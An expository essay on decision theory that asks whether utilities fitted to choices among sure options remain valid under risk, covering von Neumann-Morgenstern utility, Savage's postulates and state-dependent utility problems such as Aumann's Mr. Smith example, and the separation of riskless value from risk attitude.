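# Whether utilities recovered from choices among sure options remain valid under risk

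## What choices among sure options reveal and what risky choices add

In economics and decision theory, a utility is a number that represents how much a person wants an outcome. Researchers can't observe utilities directly, so they infer them from choices. The easiest choices to observe are those among sure options, whose outcomes are certain, such as a cup of tea or a cup of coffee. But a patient deciding whether to have an operation, or a driver deciding whether to insure a car, faces something closer to a lottery, an option that gives each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Economists have long asked whether utilities fitted to choices among sure options still hold for lotteries. The question now also matters in AI, because developers fit numerical rewards to people's choices and then build systems that pursue those rewards when the results of an action are uncertain.

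Choices among sure options reveal little about utility. In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued that choices are the only secure evidence about utility and that they yield only a ranking. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit every choice this person makes, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Such numbers are called an ordinal utility because they represent only the ranking, so any increasing transformation of them works equally well. With a cardinal utility, one can also compare differences and say, for instance, that the step from milk to coffee is larger than the step from coffee to tea. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

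For much of economics, the ranking is enough. *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2005) recounts how Pareto and others understood that a theory of consumer choices, prices and equilibria needs only ordinal utility. Under risk, the ranking is not enough even with only three outcomes.

Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer a trip to Rome to a trip to Lyon, and Lyon to a week at home. Let home have utility 0 and Rome utility 1 for each of them, and suppose Lyon's utility is 0.3 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben. If both always choose what they prefer, they make the same choice from any selection of the three sure options, so no number of such choices can reveal this difference. Now suppose they must choose between Lyon for certain and a coin toss that gives Rome on heads and home on tails. Under expected utility, the standard rule, a person values a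 lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The toss is therefore worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 to both of them. Ana takes the toss, because 0.5 is more than 0.3, and Ben takes Lyon, which he values at 0.7.

This threatened the idea of maximising expected utility. If 0.3 and 0.7 represent the same ranking equally well, then which option has the higher expected utility depends on which number someone happens to choose.

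### How lotteries give a cardinal scale

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey realized that people's choices under uncertainty reveal more than how they rank the options. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

Their method assumes that Ana maximizes expected utility and infers her utilities from her preferences among lotteries. We set the utility of home at 0 and Rome at 1, then offer Ana lotteries between Rome and home, varying the probability of Rome until she finds the lottery exactly as good as Lyon. A lottery that gives Rome with probability *p* has expected utility *p*, so Lyon must have utility *p* too. For Ana, *p* is 0.3. For an outcome she likes better than Rome, such as a trip to Kyoto, we find the probability *x* of Kyoto, with home otherwise, that makes the lottery exactly as good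 as Rome. Then *x* times the utility of Kyoto equals 1, so if *x* is one half, Kyoto has utility 2. For an outcome worse than home, such as a week in hospital, we use lotteries between Rome and hospital. If she finds an 80% chance of Rome and a 20% chance of hospital exactly as good as home, then 0.8 + 0.2*u* = 0, so hospital has utility −4.

The textbook defends assuming expected utility in order to measure utilities, though this may look circular. It argues that every measurement of something unobserved relies on an assumption about how it relates to what we can observe, and that the assumption can fail. In *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, the historian of economics Moscati works through a test of expected utility that the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1948. A person finds $600 for sure exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of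 $1,000 and a 0.4 chance of $500. If the utility of $500 is set at 0 and that of $1,000 at 1, the utility of $600 is 0.6. She also finds $1,000 for sure exactly as good as a 0.2 chance of $10,000 and a 0.8 chance of $500, so the utility of $10,000 is 5. She must then find $600 for sure exactly as good as a 0.12 chance of $10,000 and a 0.88 chance of $500, since 0.12 × 5 is 0.6. If she does not, she is not maximising expected utility on any scale.

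Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what a person's preferences must be like for the method never to break down. In modern versions the conditions, or axioms, are these:

- Completeness: of any two options, sure or risky, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
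- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery that gives A with some probability, and C otherwise, to the same lottery with B in A's place.
- Reduction: only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, however many stages of chance lead up to them.

Continuity can look harmless, but it is a demanding assumption. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* points out that, on the harshest reading of continuity, anyone who prefers green socks to red must accept some tiny loss in the probability of immortality to get the green ones. Independence has caused more argument. Economists did not state it separately until Jacob Marschak did so in 1950, and according to HET Website's *The Early Debates*, Edmond Malinvaud then showed in 1952 that the axioms of 1944 already implied it. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, reconstructs Paul Samuelson's defence of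 independence using two lotteries. In one, a coin decides between A and C, and in the other, between B and C. If tails comes up, you get C whichever lottery you chose. So tails gives you no reason to choose either lottery, and you may as well choose by comparing A with B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms has a utility function whose probability-weighted average ranks all lotteries as the person does. This function is the person's risky utility, also called von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. They also proved that it is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so one may only multiply all the numbers by the same positive constant and add a constant to them all. Ana's 0, 0.3 and 1 can become 0, 30 and 100, or 10, 13 and 20. In every version, Lyon lies three tenths of the way from home to Rome. One can no longer move Lyon to 0.7 while home stays at 0 and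 Rome at 1, although that change would leave all her sure choices the same. Rome still cannot be called "three times as good" as Lyon, because ratios of utilities change with the zero.

### Cardinal scales without lotteries

Lotteries are one way to measure how far apart the outcomes lie. A cardinal scale obtained without lotteries is a riskless utility. Suppose for now that Ana's 0.3 and Ben's 0.7 are the same under every method.

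The most direct way to find the number is to ask Ana how strong her preferences are. The economists Ragnar Frisch (in 1926) and Franz Alt (in 1936) showed that a cardinal utility can be derived from such judgements. Abdellaoui and colleagues give the example of preferring $10 to $0 more strongly than $110 to $100. Ana would say that going from Lyon to Rome is a bigger improvement than going from home to Lyon, which puts Lyon below 0.5, and comparisons with further destinations would narrow the number down. Most economists have refused to count such answers as evidence because they rest on introspection and nobody has to act on them.

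Another way uses the fact that people do not always choose the same thing. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone asked subjects to compare pairs of stimuli, such as two lights, and noted that a person who sees the same pair again will sometimes reverse the answer. He ranked the stimuli by how often each one won. One can go further and read the size of the gap from the frequency, and this is the idea of a random utility model: noise is added to the utility of each option, and the person takes whichever option comes out higher at that moment. The larger the true difference, the less often noise overturns it. In the logistic version, which goes by the names of Boltzmann choice and the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B is

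1 / (1 + e^(−k(u(A) − u(B)))),

where *k* is larger the less noise there is. With *k* at 4, Ana takes Lyon over home about 77% of the time and Rome over Lyon about 94% of the time. For Ben the two percentages change places. So sure choices do tell Ana and Ben apart after all, provided that they make mistakes.

The accuracy of the scale depends on the assumption about the noise. Someone may waver between Lyon and home because the two are hard to compare, even though one would suit her far better. The formula would then put them too close together. Assuming a different noise distribution would also produce different utility gaps from the same choice frequencies.

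Trade-offs against a second good can show where Lyon sits on the scale without relying on mistakes. Suppose the second good is days of leave, and the value of the trip and the value of the leave add up. If swapping home for Lyon just makes up for a cut in leave from ten days to seven, and swapping Lyon for Rome just makes up for the same cut, the two swaps are worth the same and Lyon sits at 0.5. Ana would accept a much deeper cut to swap Lyon for Rome than to swap home for Lyon, so for her Lyon sits below 0.5. This method depends on the assumption that the two values add up, which fails if days of leave are worth more to her when she is in Rome.

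Utilities can also be added over time instead. Suppose Ana and Ben each plan two summers, either both in Lyon or one in Rome and one at home. If they sum the utilities without discounting the later summer, the mixed plan is worth 1 to each of them. Two summers in Lyon are worth 0.6 to Ana, so she takes the mixed plan, and 1.4 to Ben, so he goes to Lyon twice. The arithmetic is the same as for the coin toss, with every value doubled. Yet a person could easily answer the two questions differently. She might be happy with the mixed plan, because she is certain to see Rome, and still refuse to toss a coin between Rome and home.

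The mathematics does not require these scales to agree with each other or with risky utility. Abdellaoui and colleagues report a post-war consensus that economists need cardinal numbers for several purposes, including analysing risk, analysing choices over time and comparing social welfare, but should use each set of numbers only in its own domain and not equate it with the others.

### The post-war dispute over what risky utility measures

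Economists had not always distinguished the utility behind riskless choices from the utility behind risky ones. When Daniel Bernoulli proposed expected utility in 1738, he treated utility as a general index of goodness, not one restricted to risky decisions. In 1890 Alfred Marshall pointed out that if each extra pound brings less utility than the one before, and people maximise the expected value of that same utility, they will be averse to risk. So when von Neumann and Morgenstern produced a cardinal utility in 1944, many readers thought they had revived the old idea of measurable satisfaction. Samuelson and William Baumol attacked the theory partly on that ground. Early in the debate, the theory's supporters also took the new function to be the one that earlier economists had used for riskless choices.

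That reading did not last. Quiggin (2002) notes in *Expected utility* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had denied that the cardinal character of their utility had any normative significance. By 1954 Savage was warning readers not to confuse their utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations." Samuelson had by then accepted expected utility. Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, traces his change of mind to letters he exchanged with Savage, Friedman and Marschak in 1950. During that correspondence, Savage also revised his own reasons for supporting the theory.

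Friedman and Savage had already written in 1948 that Marshall had not needed "any quantitative concept of utility" to analyse riskless choices. If that is right, riskless choices leave the quantities open, and risky choices can determine them. Friedman and Savage also held that people behave only *as if* they calculated expected utilities, and that the one test of this hypothesis is whether its predictions are accurate enough. To explain why the same person buys both insurance and gambles, they drew a utility curve for wealth on which each extra dollar adds less utility than the last over some ranges and more over others. The curve can be tested as a hypothesis about choices. If it also described satisfaction, it would mean that over some range each further dollar pleases a gambler more than the last, and nobody had evidence for that.

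The as-if view also led to experiments. In 1949 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee had ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen accept or refuse gambles on poker dice for small sums of real money. Their subjects wavered, as Thurstone's had, so Mosteller and Nogee used choice frequencies, as he had, to decide when a person counted as indifferent. They concluded that one can measure utility in the laboratory and that their results supported expected utility. The experiment did not also measure utility from riskless choices, so it could not show whether the two measurements agree.

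Abdellaoui and colleagues name Daniel Ellsberg, writing in 1954, among those who stressed that the rate at which riskless utility diminishes is different from a person's attitude to risk. Baumol, by then reconciled to the theory, argued in 1958 that in the older economists' sense the index "turns out to be just an ordinal measure", a line quoted in a post on Econlib. The reason, as the HET Website explains, is that the theory starts with preferences among lotteries and derives the numbers for outcomes from them. Ana's values were 0 for home, 0.3 for Lyon, 0.5 for the coin toss and 1 for Rome. Squaring them gives 0, 0.09, 0.25 and 1, which ranks her options, including the toss, in the same order. The only thing lost is that the toss's value is no longer the average of the values of Rome and home. So 0.3 is special because it makes the averaging work, and that alone is no reason to think that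 it measures how much she would enjoy Lyon.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa (1957) among those who see the utility function as merely a convenient way to represent preferences. It lists the French economist Maurice Allais among those who think the function corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire.

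Baumol seems right that the theorem gives no grounds for equating risky utility with satisfaction, but this does not show that the two differ. A person's risky utility might still match her judged strengths of preference, and only measurement could show whether it does. Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, reports that there is still no consensus on the broader question of whether the utility function corresponds to anything in the mind.

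### Three questions in one

Whether sure-option utilities remain valid under risk is really three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

A ranking of sure options does not by itself fix a cardinal utility scale, as the example of Ana and Ben shows. Fixing one requires a further assumption, either about noise in the choices or about how utility adds up across goods or over time. Anyone who reports a cardinal utility from sure choices has made some such assumption, and it can be wrong even when no risk is involved.

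Even if riskless methods do fix a scale, that scale may not predict what a person chooses under risk. Suppose every riskless method puts Lyon at 0.3 for Ana. Expected utility on that scale predicts that she takes the coin toss. She may refuse it because she hates to leave her holiday to chance, or because she treats a stated probability of one half as if it were smaller, which economists call probability weighting. In either case, 0.3 could still be a good measure of how much she wants Lyon, but it would be a bad guide to whether she takes the toss.

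An outcome that comes from a gamble may not be the same as that outcome when it is chosen. Ana may enjoy a week at home that she chose, but not the same week after losing the toss for Rome. The HET Website has a similar case with two travel agencies. One offers an 80% chance of a ticket to Paris, and the other offers an 80% chance of a ticket to London. At either agency, customers who don't win the ticket get a seat at a film that takes place in Paris. Independence implies that anyone who prefers Paris to London should choose the first agency. But someone who has just missed the real Paris may be miserable at the film, and a person who foresees this might choose the London agency. Savage's theory of choice without stated probabilities faces a related difficulty with the constant act, its counterpart of a sure option, which gives the same outcome whatever the state of the world.

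An obvious repair is to describe the outcomes more finely. *VNM expected utility theory* considers a parent who is indifferent between her son getting a free car and her daughter getting it, but would rather toss a coin for it than hand it to either. Independence rules out this preference. It makes sense if "her son gets the car by a fair toss" is a separate and slightly better outcome than "her son gets the car". The post acknowledges that this repair undermines the theorem, whose proof assumes that the source of chance does not matter to the person. The repair also adds outcomes whose utilities cannot be recovered from choices among sure options, since no sure option gives the son the car by a fair toss.

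## Savage's theory and the question of which options count as sure

Ana knew the odds of the coin toss between Rome and home. In most decisions nobody states the odds, and two people may disagree about them. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage extended expected utility to such decisions by inferring a person's probabilities and utilities together from her choices.

Savage starts with a set of states of the world, which cover every way things might be as far as the person knows, and a set of outcomes. An act assigns an outcome to each state. In his first example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

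| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs ruined |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

None of the acts in the table is a constant act, Savage's counterpart of a sure option. Even throwing the egg away has two possible outcomes, because it wastes a good egg in one state but not in the other.

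### What the postulates require

Savage's postulates are conditions on a person's preferences among acts. P1 requires these preferences to be complete and transitive. P2, the sure-thing principle, requires that when two acts give the same outcome in some states, the choice between them does not depend on what that outcome is. P2 is the counterpart of the independence axiom for lotteries and the postulate that Allais's paradox challenges. P5 requires the person to prefer at least one outcome to another. P6 requires that the states can be divided finely enough that changing an act on any single piece never overturns a strict preference.

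The other two postulates, P3 and P4, determine whether an outcome has a value independent of the state in which it occurs. Suppose Ana prefers Rome to Lyon when both are constant acts. By P3, she must also prefer "Rome if it rains" to "Lyon if it rains", as long as both acts give the same outcome if it stays dry. The only exception is for events she treats as impossible, because she does not care what she gets in them.

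Savage's own picnic example shows how easily someone can break P3. A woman shopping before a picnic would rather have a bathing suit than a tennis racquet if the picnic is near water, and the racquet if it is near a tennis court. Savage answered that the real outcomes are experiences rather than the suit or the racquet. One such experience is a refreshing swim with friends, and another is sitting on a beach with a new racquet while the friends swim.

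P4 concerns bets. If Ana would rather bet on rain than on sunshine when the prize is Rome and she gets home if she loses, then she must also prefer to bet on rain when the prize is Lyon. Otherwise we could not tell from her bets which event she thinks more likely. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, explain that P3 keeps the order of the outcomes the same in every state, while P4 is mainly responsible for keeping the relative sizes of the utility differences the same.

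### Where the utility scale comes from

Choices between constant acts reveal only a ranking, as Ana's and Ben's sure choices did, because the likelihood of the states doesn't affect them. To get a utility scale, Savage has to use acts whose outcomes vary with the state.

Savage first ranks events by how probable Ana thinks they are. She chooses between "Rome if it rains, otherwise home" and "Rome if the train is late, otherwise home", and her choice shows whether she thinks rain or a late train is more probable. Assigning numbers to this ranking requires many small events that she regards as equally likely. If a bag holds ten tickets and Ana does not mind which one wins her the trip to Rome, each ticket has probability 1/10 for her. P6 guarantees divisions fine enough to measure any event's probability this way.

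One can measure Lyon's utility only at this stage, using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method with Ana's own probabilities in place of stated ones. She finds Lyon for certain and an act that gives Rome if one of three named tickets is drawn from the bag, and home otherwise, equally good. With home at 0 and Rome at 1, Lyon again has a risky utility of 0.3. The constant acts supply the ranking and the two fixed points, 0 and 1, but every number in between comes from a choice involving an act with an uncertain outcome.

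Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that Savage needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, to derive probabilities. However, he tacitly assumes a constant act for every outcome when he derives utilities.

### Mr. Smith's bets

The mathematician Robert Aumann raised a difficulty with this in his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. In his example, a Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose we let him bet money on her survival to find out how likely he thinks it is. But money may not mean the same to him if she dies.

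Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers several ways in which Mr. Smith might change if his wife dies. In one, he becomes more cautious, so that *x* dollars have utility *x* for him while she lives but √*x* if she dies. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and he can bet either on her death or on a narrower event, with probability 1/10, in which she lives. If the prize is $100, betting on the narrower event has expected utility 0.1 × 100 = 10 and betting on her death has 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he bets on the narrower event. If the prize is $9, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets on her death. His choice depends on the size of the prize, which violates P4, so his bets give no consistent ranking of the events.

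In another version, the man would become an ascetic if his wife died and would then prefer less money to more. If *x* dollars would have utility −*x* for him as a widower and he gives her death a probability of 1/3, winning $1 if she dies is worth −1/3 to him. He would rather have the $1 prize depend on an impossible event, which is worth 0. P3 rules out this pattern, which, taken at face value, would mean that he thinks the impossible event more likely than her death.

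Both changes show up in Mr. Smith's choices. Suppose instead that every sum is worth half as much to him if she dies, and that he again gives her an even chance. A prize of $100 then adds 0.5 × 100 = 50 to the value of an act if he wins it when she lives, and 0.5 × 50 = 25 if he wins it when she dies. Savage's method treats the $100 as the same outcome in both cases, so it attributes the whole difference to belief and gives her survival a probability of 2/3. Mr. Smith satisfies P3 and P4, and he would make the same bets as a man who thinks her chances are 2/3 and values money the same either way. His grief does not show in the bets either, because it lowers the value of every act by the same amount.

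This works for any set of probabilities. A utility is state-independent if an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose that such a utility *u*, with probabilities *p*, represents someone's choices. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, takes any other probabilities *q*, as long as neither *p* nor *q* gives any state a probability of zero, and multiplies the utility in each state *s* by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). Since

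*q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] × *u* = *p*(*s*) × *u*,

every act keeps the expected utility it had, and so every choice stays the same. Only the product of probability and utility in each state has any meaning, as Wakker and Zank put it. Savage's theorem does prove that the probabilities are unique, but only among representations whose utility is state-independent. P3 and P4 hold whichever representation is the true one, so they cannot justify that restriction.

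In the extreme case, payoffs in some state have no utility. The 2015 paper describes an expert on a foreign election who is sure that a certain candidate will win, and who thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. She has no reason to bet on him, so anyone who infers her beliefs from her bets will conclude that he cannot win.

### A sure dollar or a sure hundred yen

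Mr. Smith's case is a problem about which options count as sure, as well as about beliefs. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in 1990 with an example about currencies.

Suppose a trader will be paid tomorrow, when a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen. Her utility is linear in money, and she is indifferent between winning a dollar if the rate is 100 and winning a dollar if the rate is 200. If we treat dollars as constant, so that a dollar is the same outcome at either rate, her indifference means that she assigns each rate a probability of 1/2.

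In yen, one of the same two bets pays 100 yen at the first rate and the other pays 200 yen at the second, and she is indifferent between them. If a yen is the same outcome at either rate, the first rate must be twice as likely as the second to make up for the smaller prize, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

Both descriptions predict every choice correctly. For example, both imply that she finds $0.75 exactly as good as 100 yen. In dollars, the 100 yen will be worth $1 or $0.50 with equal probability, which averages $0.75. In yen, the $0.75 will be worth 75 yen with probability 2/3 or 150 yen with probability 1/3, which averages 100 yen. But they differ on which option is sure. If she trades the 100 yen for $0.75, she gives up a gamble for a sure amount under the first description, and a sure amount for a gamble under the second.

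So a choice that looks like one between two sure options may be risky under another description. This does not affect predictions of her choices if her probabilities stay the same or if she updates them on new evidence. Suppose she sees evidence that is twice as likely at the first rate as at the second. The dollar probabilities move to 2/3 and 1/3 and the yen probabilities to 4/5 and 1/5, and on either account a dollar at the first rate is now worth twice as much to her as a dollar at the second. Wakker and Zank point out more generally that Bayesian updating does not require separate prior probabilities.

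The two descriptions can lead to different predictions when the probabilities come from someone else. Suppose the trader defers to a forecaster who gives the first rate a probability of 0.6, and she must choose between winning a dollar if the first rate holds and winning a dollar if the second does. If dollars are constant, the first bet is worth 0.6 and the second 0.4, so she takes the first. If yen are constant, the first is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 and the second 0.4 × 200 = 80, so she takes the second. Her earlier choices fit both descriptions perfectly, so we cannot use them to decide which prediction to trust. Anyone, such as an adviser, who combines a person's fitted utilities with better probabilities than the person's own has to settle which outcomes are really constant.

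### Sure options that nobody could offer

Savage's answer to the picnic problem was to describe outcomes so fully that their value no longer depends on the state. But fuller descriptions make the constant acts harder to believe in. A good six-egg omelet can be made from these six eggs only if the sixth is good, yet, as Gaifman and Liu observe, the corresponding constant act would have to produce one even when the sixth is rotten. Likewise, the constant act for the refreshing swim would have to provide that swim even on a day when the woman is sitting beside a tennis court with no water in sight.

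Aumann made this objection too. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, quotes his example of a nonsensical act: "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise." Savage replied that he could at least imagine Mr. Smith's wife dying in the medical sense and being given back to him in good health. He also admitted that he had no recipe for choosing states and outcomes so that the postulates hold, and considered choosing them an art.

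The reply requires a lot of the person whose utilities we want to measure. Nobody can choose an imaginary act, so people can only report a preference about one by answering a question, and Savage's theory was attractive partly because it relied on choices.

Schipper argues that every constant act has this problem once the states are fully described. In his example, someone decides whether to own a firm, and the possible outcomes are $100 and $0. A full description of a state specifies the result of each action, so there are four states. Both actions pay $100 in one state, neither does in another, and only one does in each of the other two. Where neither action pays, the person cannot get $100, so the act "$100 in every state" contradicts the description of that state. The act "$0 in every state" likewise contradicts the description of the state where both actions pay. Assigning $100 or $0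 to each state gives sixteen acts, but only four are consistent with the state descriptions.

One could drop the two states in which both actions have the same result, but that assumes the person gives them no probability. One could also keep all the states and use only the four coherent acts, but those provide much less evidence about the person's beliefs. *States and Contingencies*, by Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, instead replaces states with "contingencies", which need not settle every uncertainty, so that preferences over what happens in each remain observable in principle.

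Sums of money seem easier to treat as sure options, because one can pay someone the same sum whether the egg is good or rotten. Gaifman and Liu object that if we must first convert all outcomes into dollars, the theory loses its main attraction, its ability to evaluate outcomes other than money and goods. The trader's example raises another doubt, since a fixed sum of money is constant only relative to a currency.

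### Repairs, and what they need to observe

Gaifman and Liu's own system keeps only two constant acts, one better than the other, and allows only acts with finitely many outcomes. For any act ranked between these two, they find an event such that getting the better outcome if the event occurs, and the worse one otherwise, is exactly as good as the act. The act's utility is the probability of that event.

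Suppose the cook is 80% sure that the egg is good. The worse constant act is that nothing changes, and the better one is a small present. He finds "a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, otherwise nothing changes" exactly as good as a 40% chance of the present. The omelet then has utility 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 in the state where it can exist, and we don't need to assign it a utility in the other state. The scale comes entirely from acts that vary with the state. This requires no new kind of data, but we must be confident that the present is worth the same to him whether the egg is good or rotten. If a rotten egg halves his pleasure in the present, the inferred probabilities will be wrong, as Mr. Smith's were. The system therefore avoids having to value a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg, but it doesn't solve the rescaling problem.

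A person's preferences can sometimes narrow down which acts to treat as constant. Hill (2007), in *When is there state independence?*, extends an earlier theorem by the economist Edi Karni by characterising the preferences for which some choice of acts can play that role and give a state-independent utility. In the currency example, suppose the trader has no use for more than one dollar. With a prize of 100 yen, she would rather bet on the first rate, where the prize is worth a whole dollar. With a prize of 200 yen, she is indifferent, because it gives her all she can use at either rate. Only dollars can play the role of the constant outcome, because her bets in yen violate P4 and her bets in dollars do not. These ordinary choices rule out yen, but they show only that dollars could be constant. Every amount of dollars might still be worth twice as much to her at one rate as at the other,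 and no choice would reveal it. To rule that out, one has to know independently that some outcomes have the same value in every state, an assumption that Wakker and Zank attribute to Karni's theorem.

Wakker and Zank propose leaving probability and utility unseparated. They drop P4, restrict outcomes to money, and assume that more money is always better. Each state gets its own function from money to value, which combines probability and utility. For the Mr. Smith who would value money half as much if widowed, *x* dollars contribute *x*/2 if his wife lives and *x*/4 if she dies. These numbers can be derived from his choices alone and predict all his bets, but they do not measure what $100 is worth to him.

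Karni and David Schmeidler instead supplement preferences among acts with preferences among lotteries whose prizes each combine a state and an outcome, such as "she dies and he has $200". *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises their result. It requires the two sets of preferences to agree within each state, and then derives unique probabilities for the states in which the person cares which outcome he gets.

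In Mr. Smith's case, we would ask him to imagine that a fair coin decides whether his wife lives. Suppose he says that an extra $100 if she lives would be exactly as good as an extra $200 if she dies. We then offer him bets on the real operation, and he is again indifferent between $100 if she lives and $200 if she dies. Since he makes the same trade in both cases, he must think that the real odds are even too. This gives us his true probability of 1/2, where Savage's method gave 2/3. However, the method relies on his answer about a coin toss that nobody can arrange. In the 2015 paper, Baccelli argues that every complete solution must extend preferences beyond choices in some such way.

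There may be an exception when people can influence which state comes about. Jacques Drèze studied such cases, and according to Baccelli's 2019 paper, the usual view is that beliefs can be inferred from choices alone only in these cases. If Mr. Smith can spend money on a better surgeon, he is choosing between chances of her survival as well as betting on it, and those choices give information about how the two states compare for him. Baccelli agrees that such influence can be enough under certain assumptions, but denies that it is necessary. He argues that, under the same assumptions, choices can also identify the beliefs of people who do not maximise expected utility, though this is little help to someone who wants to fit expected utilities.

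A more recent method, from *Belief Identification by Proxy* (Tsakas 2026), has Mr. Smith bet on a second uncertain event, the proxy, in which he has no stake once the original state is settled. Suppose that Mrs. Smith is in a trial where a coin decides whether she gets a new drug or a placebo, and that Mr. Smith does not care which she got once he knows whether she has survived. We offer him bets on the drug that count only if she lives. Money has the same value for him whether he wins or loses such a bet, because she is alive in both cases, so the bets reveal how likely he thinks it is that she got the drug, given that she lives. Suppose this probability is 0.7, and that a second set of bets, which count only if she dies, gives 0.3.

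These two numbers do not yet fix his belief about her survival, and further bets on the drug would not help, since his overall willingness to bet on it again depends on what money is worth to him in each state. The coin provides the missing number. If he accepts that she had an even chance of getting the drug, his probability of survival *p* must satisfy

0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.5,

so *p* is 1/2. Once one has his true probabilities, one can also divide them out of his bets and learn that money is worth half as much to him if she dies.

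Somebody could actually offer these bets, unlike the imagined coin toss in Karni and Schmeidler's approach. The bets work only if he thinks the proxy is related to her survival, because if both conditional answers were 0.5, every value of *p* would satisfy the equation. He must also be indifferent about the drug itself. For a widower who would torment himself over the placebo, money might be worth less in one arm of the trial than in the other.

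## A value scale and an attitude to risk inside one utility function

Suppose again that every riskless method puts Lyon at 0.3 for Ana, with home at 0 and Rome at 1, and that she refuses to give up Lyon for a coin toss between Rome and home. She may still be maximising expected utility, but with a different utility for Lyon under risk. If that utility is 0.52, for instance, she should refuse the toss, because its expected utility is only 0.5.

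On this view, Ana's risky utility *u* has two parts. A riskless utility *f* measures how much she wants each outcome, and an increasing function *g* turns those values into the numbers whose average she maximises, so *u* = *g*(*f*). Because *g* is increasing, *u* and *f* rank the sure options in the same order. But if each further unit of *f* adds less to *u* than the one before, she will be more cautious than *f* alone implies. Utilities fitted to sure options would then need to be corrected with *g* before being used for lotteries, and *g* is hard to determine.

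### Two reasons to turn down a gamble

Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, describe someone who is indifferent between three oranges for sure and a coin toss for eight oranges or none. The toss gives four oranges on average, so economists would normally call this person risk averse. But suppose that going from no oranges to three is as big an improvement for her as going from three to eight. Three oranges then lie halfway between none and eight on her riskless value scale, and the toss has the same average value. How much she values the oranges explains her choice completely, so Dyer and Sarin call her relatively risk neutral.

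A person's relative risk attitude depends on how the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the lottery, compares with the midpoint of her riskless scale. She is relatively risk averse if the certainty equivalent is below the midpoint, and relatively risk prone if it is above. This can conflict with the usual classification, which compares the certainty equivalent with the lottery's average payoff. If a lottery averages four oranges, her midpoint is three, and her certainty equivalent is three and a half, she is risk averse in the usual sense but relatively risk prone.

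Bell and Raiffa (1988), in *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion*, consider someone who finds $1,500 for sure exactly as good as an even chance of $5,000 or nothing. That is $1,000 less than the gamble's average payoff of $2,500. Part of the gap may arise because the first $2,500 is worth more to her than the second, and part because the gamble makes her nervous, which they call intrinsic risk aversion. If she says that going from nothing to $2,000 is worth as much to her as going from $2,000 to $5,000, each reason accounts for $500. Their practical reason for separating the two was that some advisers ask clients to compare only sure improvements, because gambles make people uncomfortable, and then use the answers to guide risky decisions.

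### Why *g* might have a constant shape

If *g* could have any shape, an adviser would need to ask about many lotteries to find it, and the riskless scale would save little work. But according to Dyer and Sarin, Bell and Raiffa argued that a rational person's relative risk aversion should be constant. Her attitude to a gamble would then depend on how much riskless utility she could gain or lose, not on how much she already had.

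In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2022) defends the same condition. It implies that if an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for sure, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4 for sure. The corresponding rule for money is implausible. Someone might find an even chance of owning $0 or $10,000 as good as owning $2,000, but she would hardly find an even chance of owning $100,000 or $110,000 only as good as owning $102,000, because at that level of wealth $10,000 matters much less to her. Measuring the outcomes in welfare removes this reason for treating the two gambles differently.

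There could be other reasons, however. Someone might be more cautious with her welfare when she has little of it, and that is not obviously irrational.

If the attitude is constant, *g* must be either linear or exponential, apart from the choice of zero and unit:

*g*(*x*) = *x*, or *g*(*x*) = (1 − e^(−α*x*))/α.

A positive α makes the person averse to risk in *f*, a negative α makes her seek it, and α = 0 is the linear case. With the exponential, adding an amount *y* to every *x* leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, because it multiplies each e^(−α*x*) by the same factor, e^(−α*y*). A square root does not have this property. Someone with *g*(*x*) = √*x* values an even chance of 0 or 4 the same as 1 for sure, so she prefers 1.5 for sure to the gamble. Adding 12 to every amount makes the gamble an even chance of 12 or 16, which she values the same as about 13.9 for sure, so she now prefers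 the gamble to 13.5 for sure.

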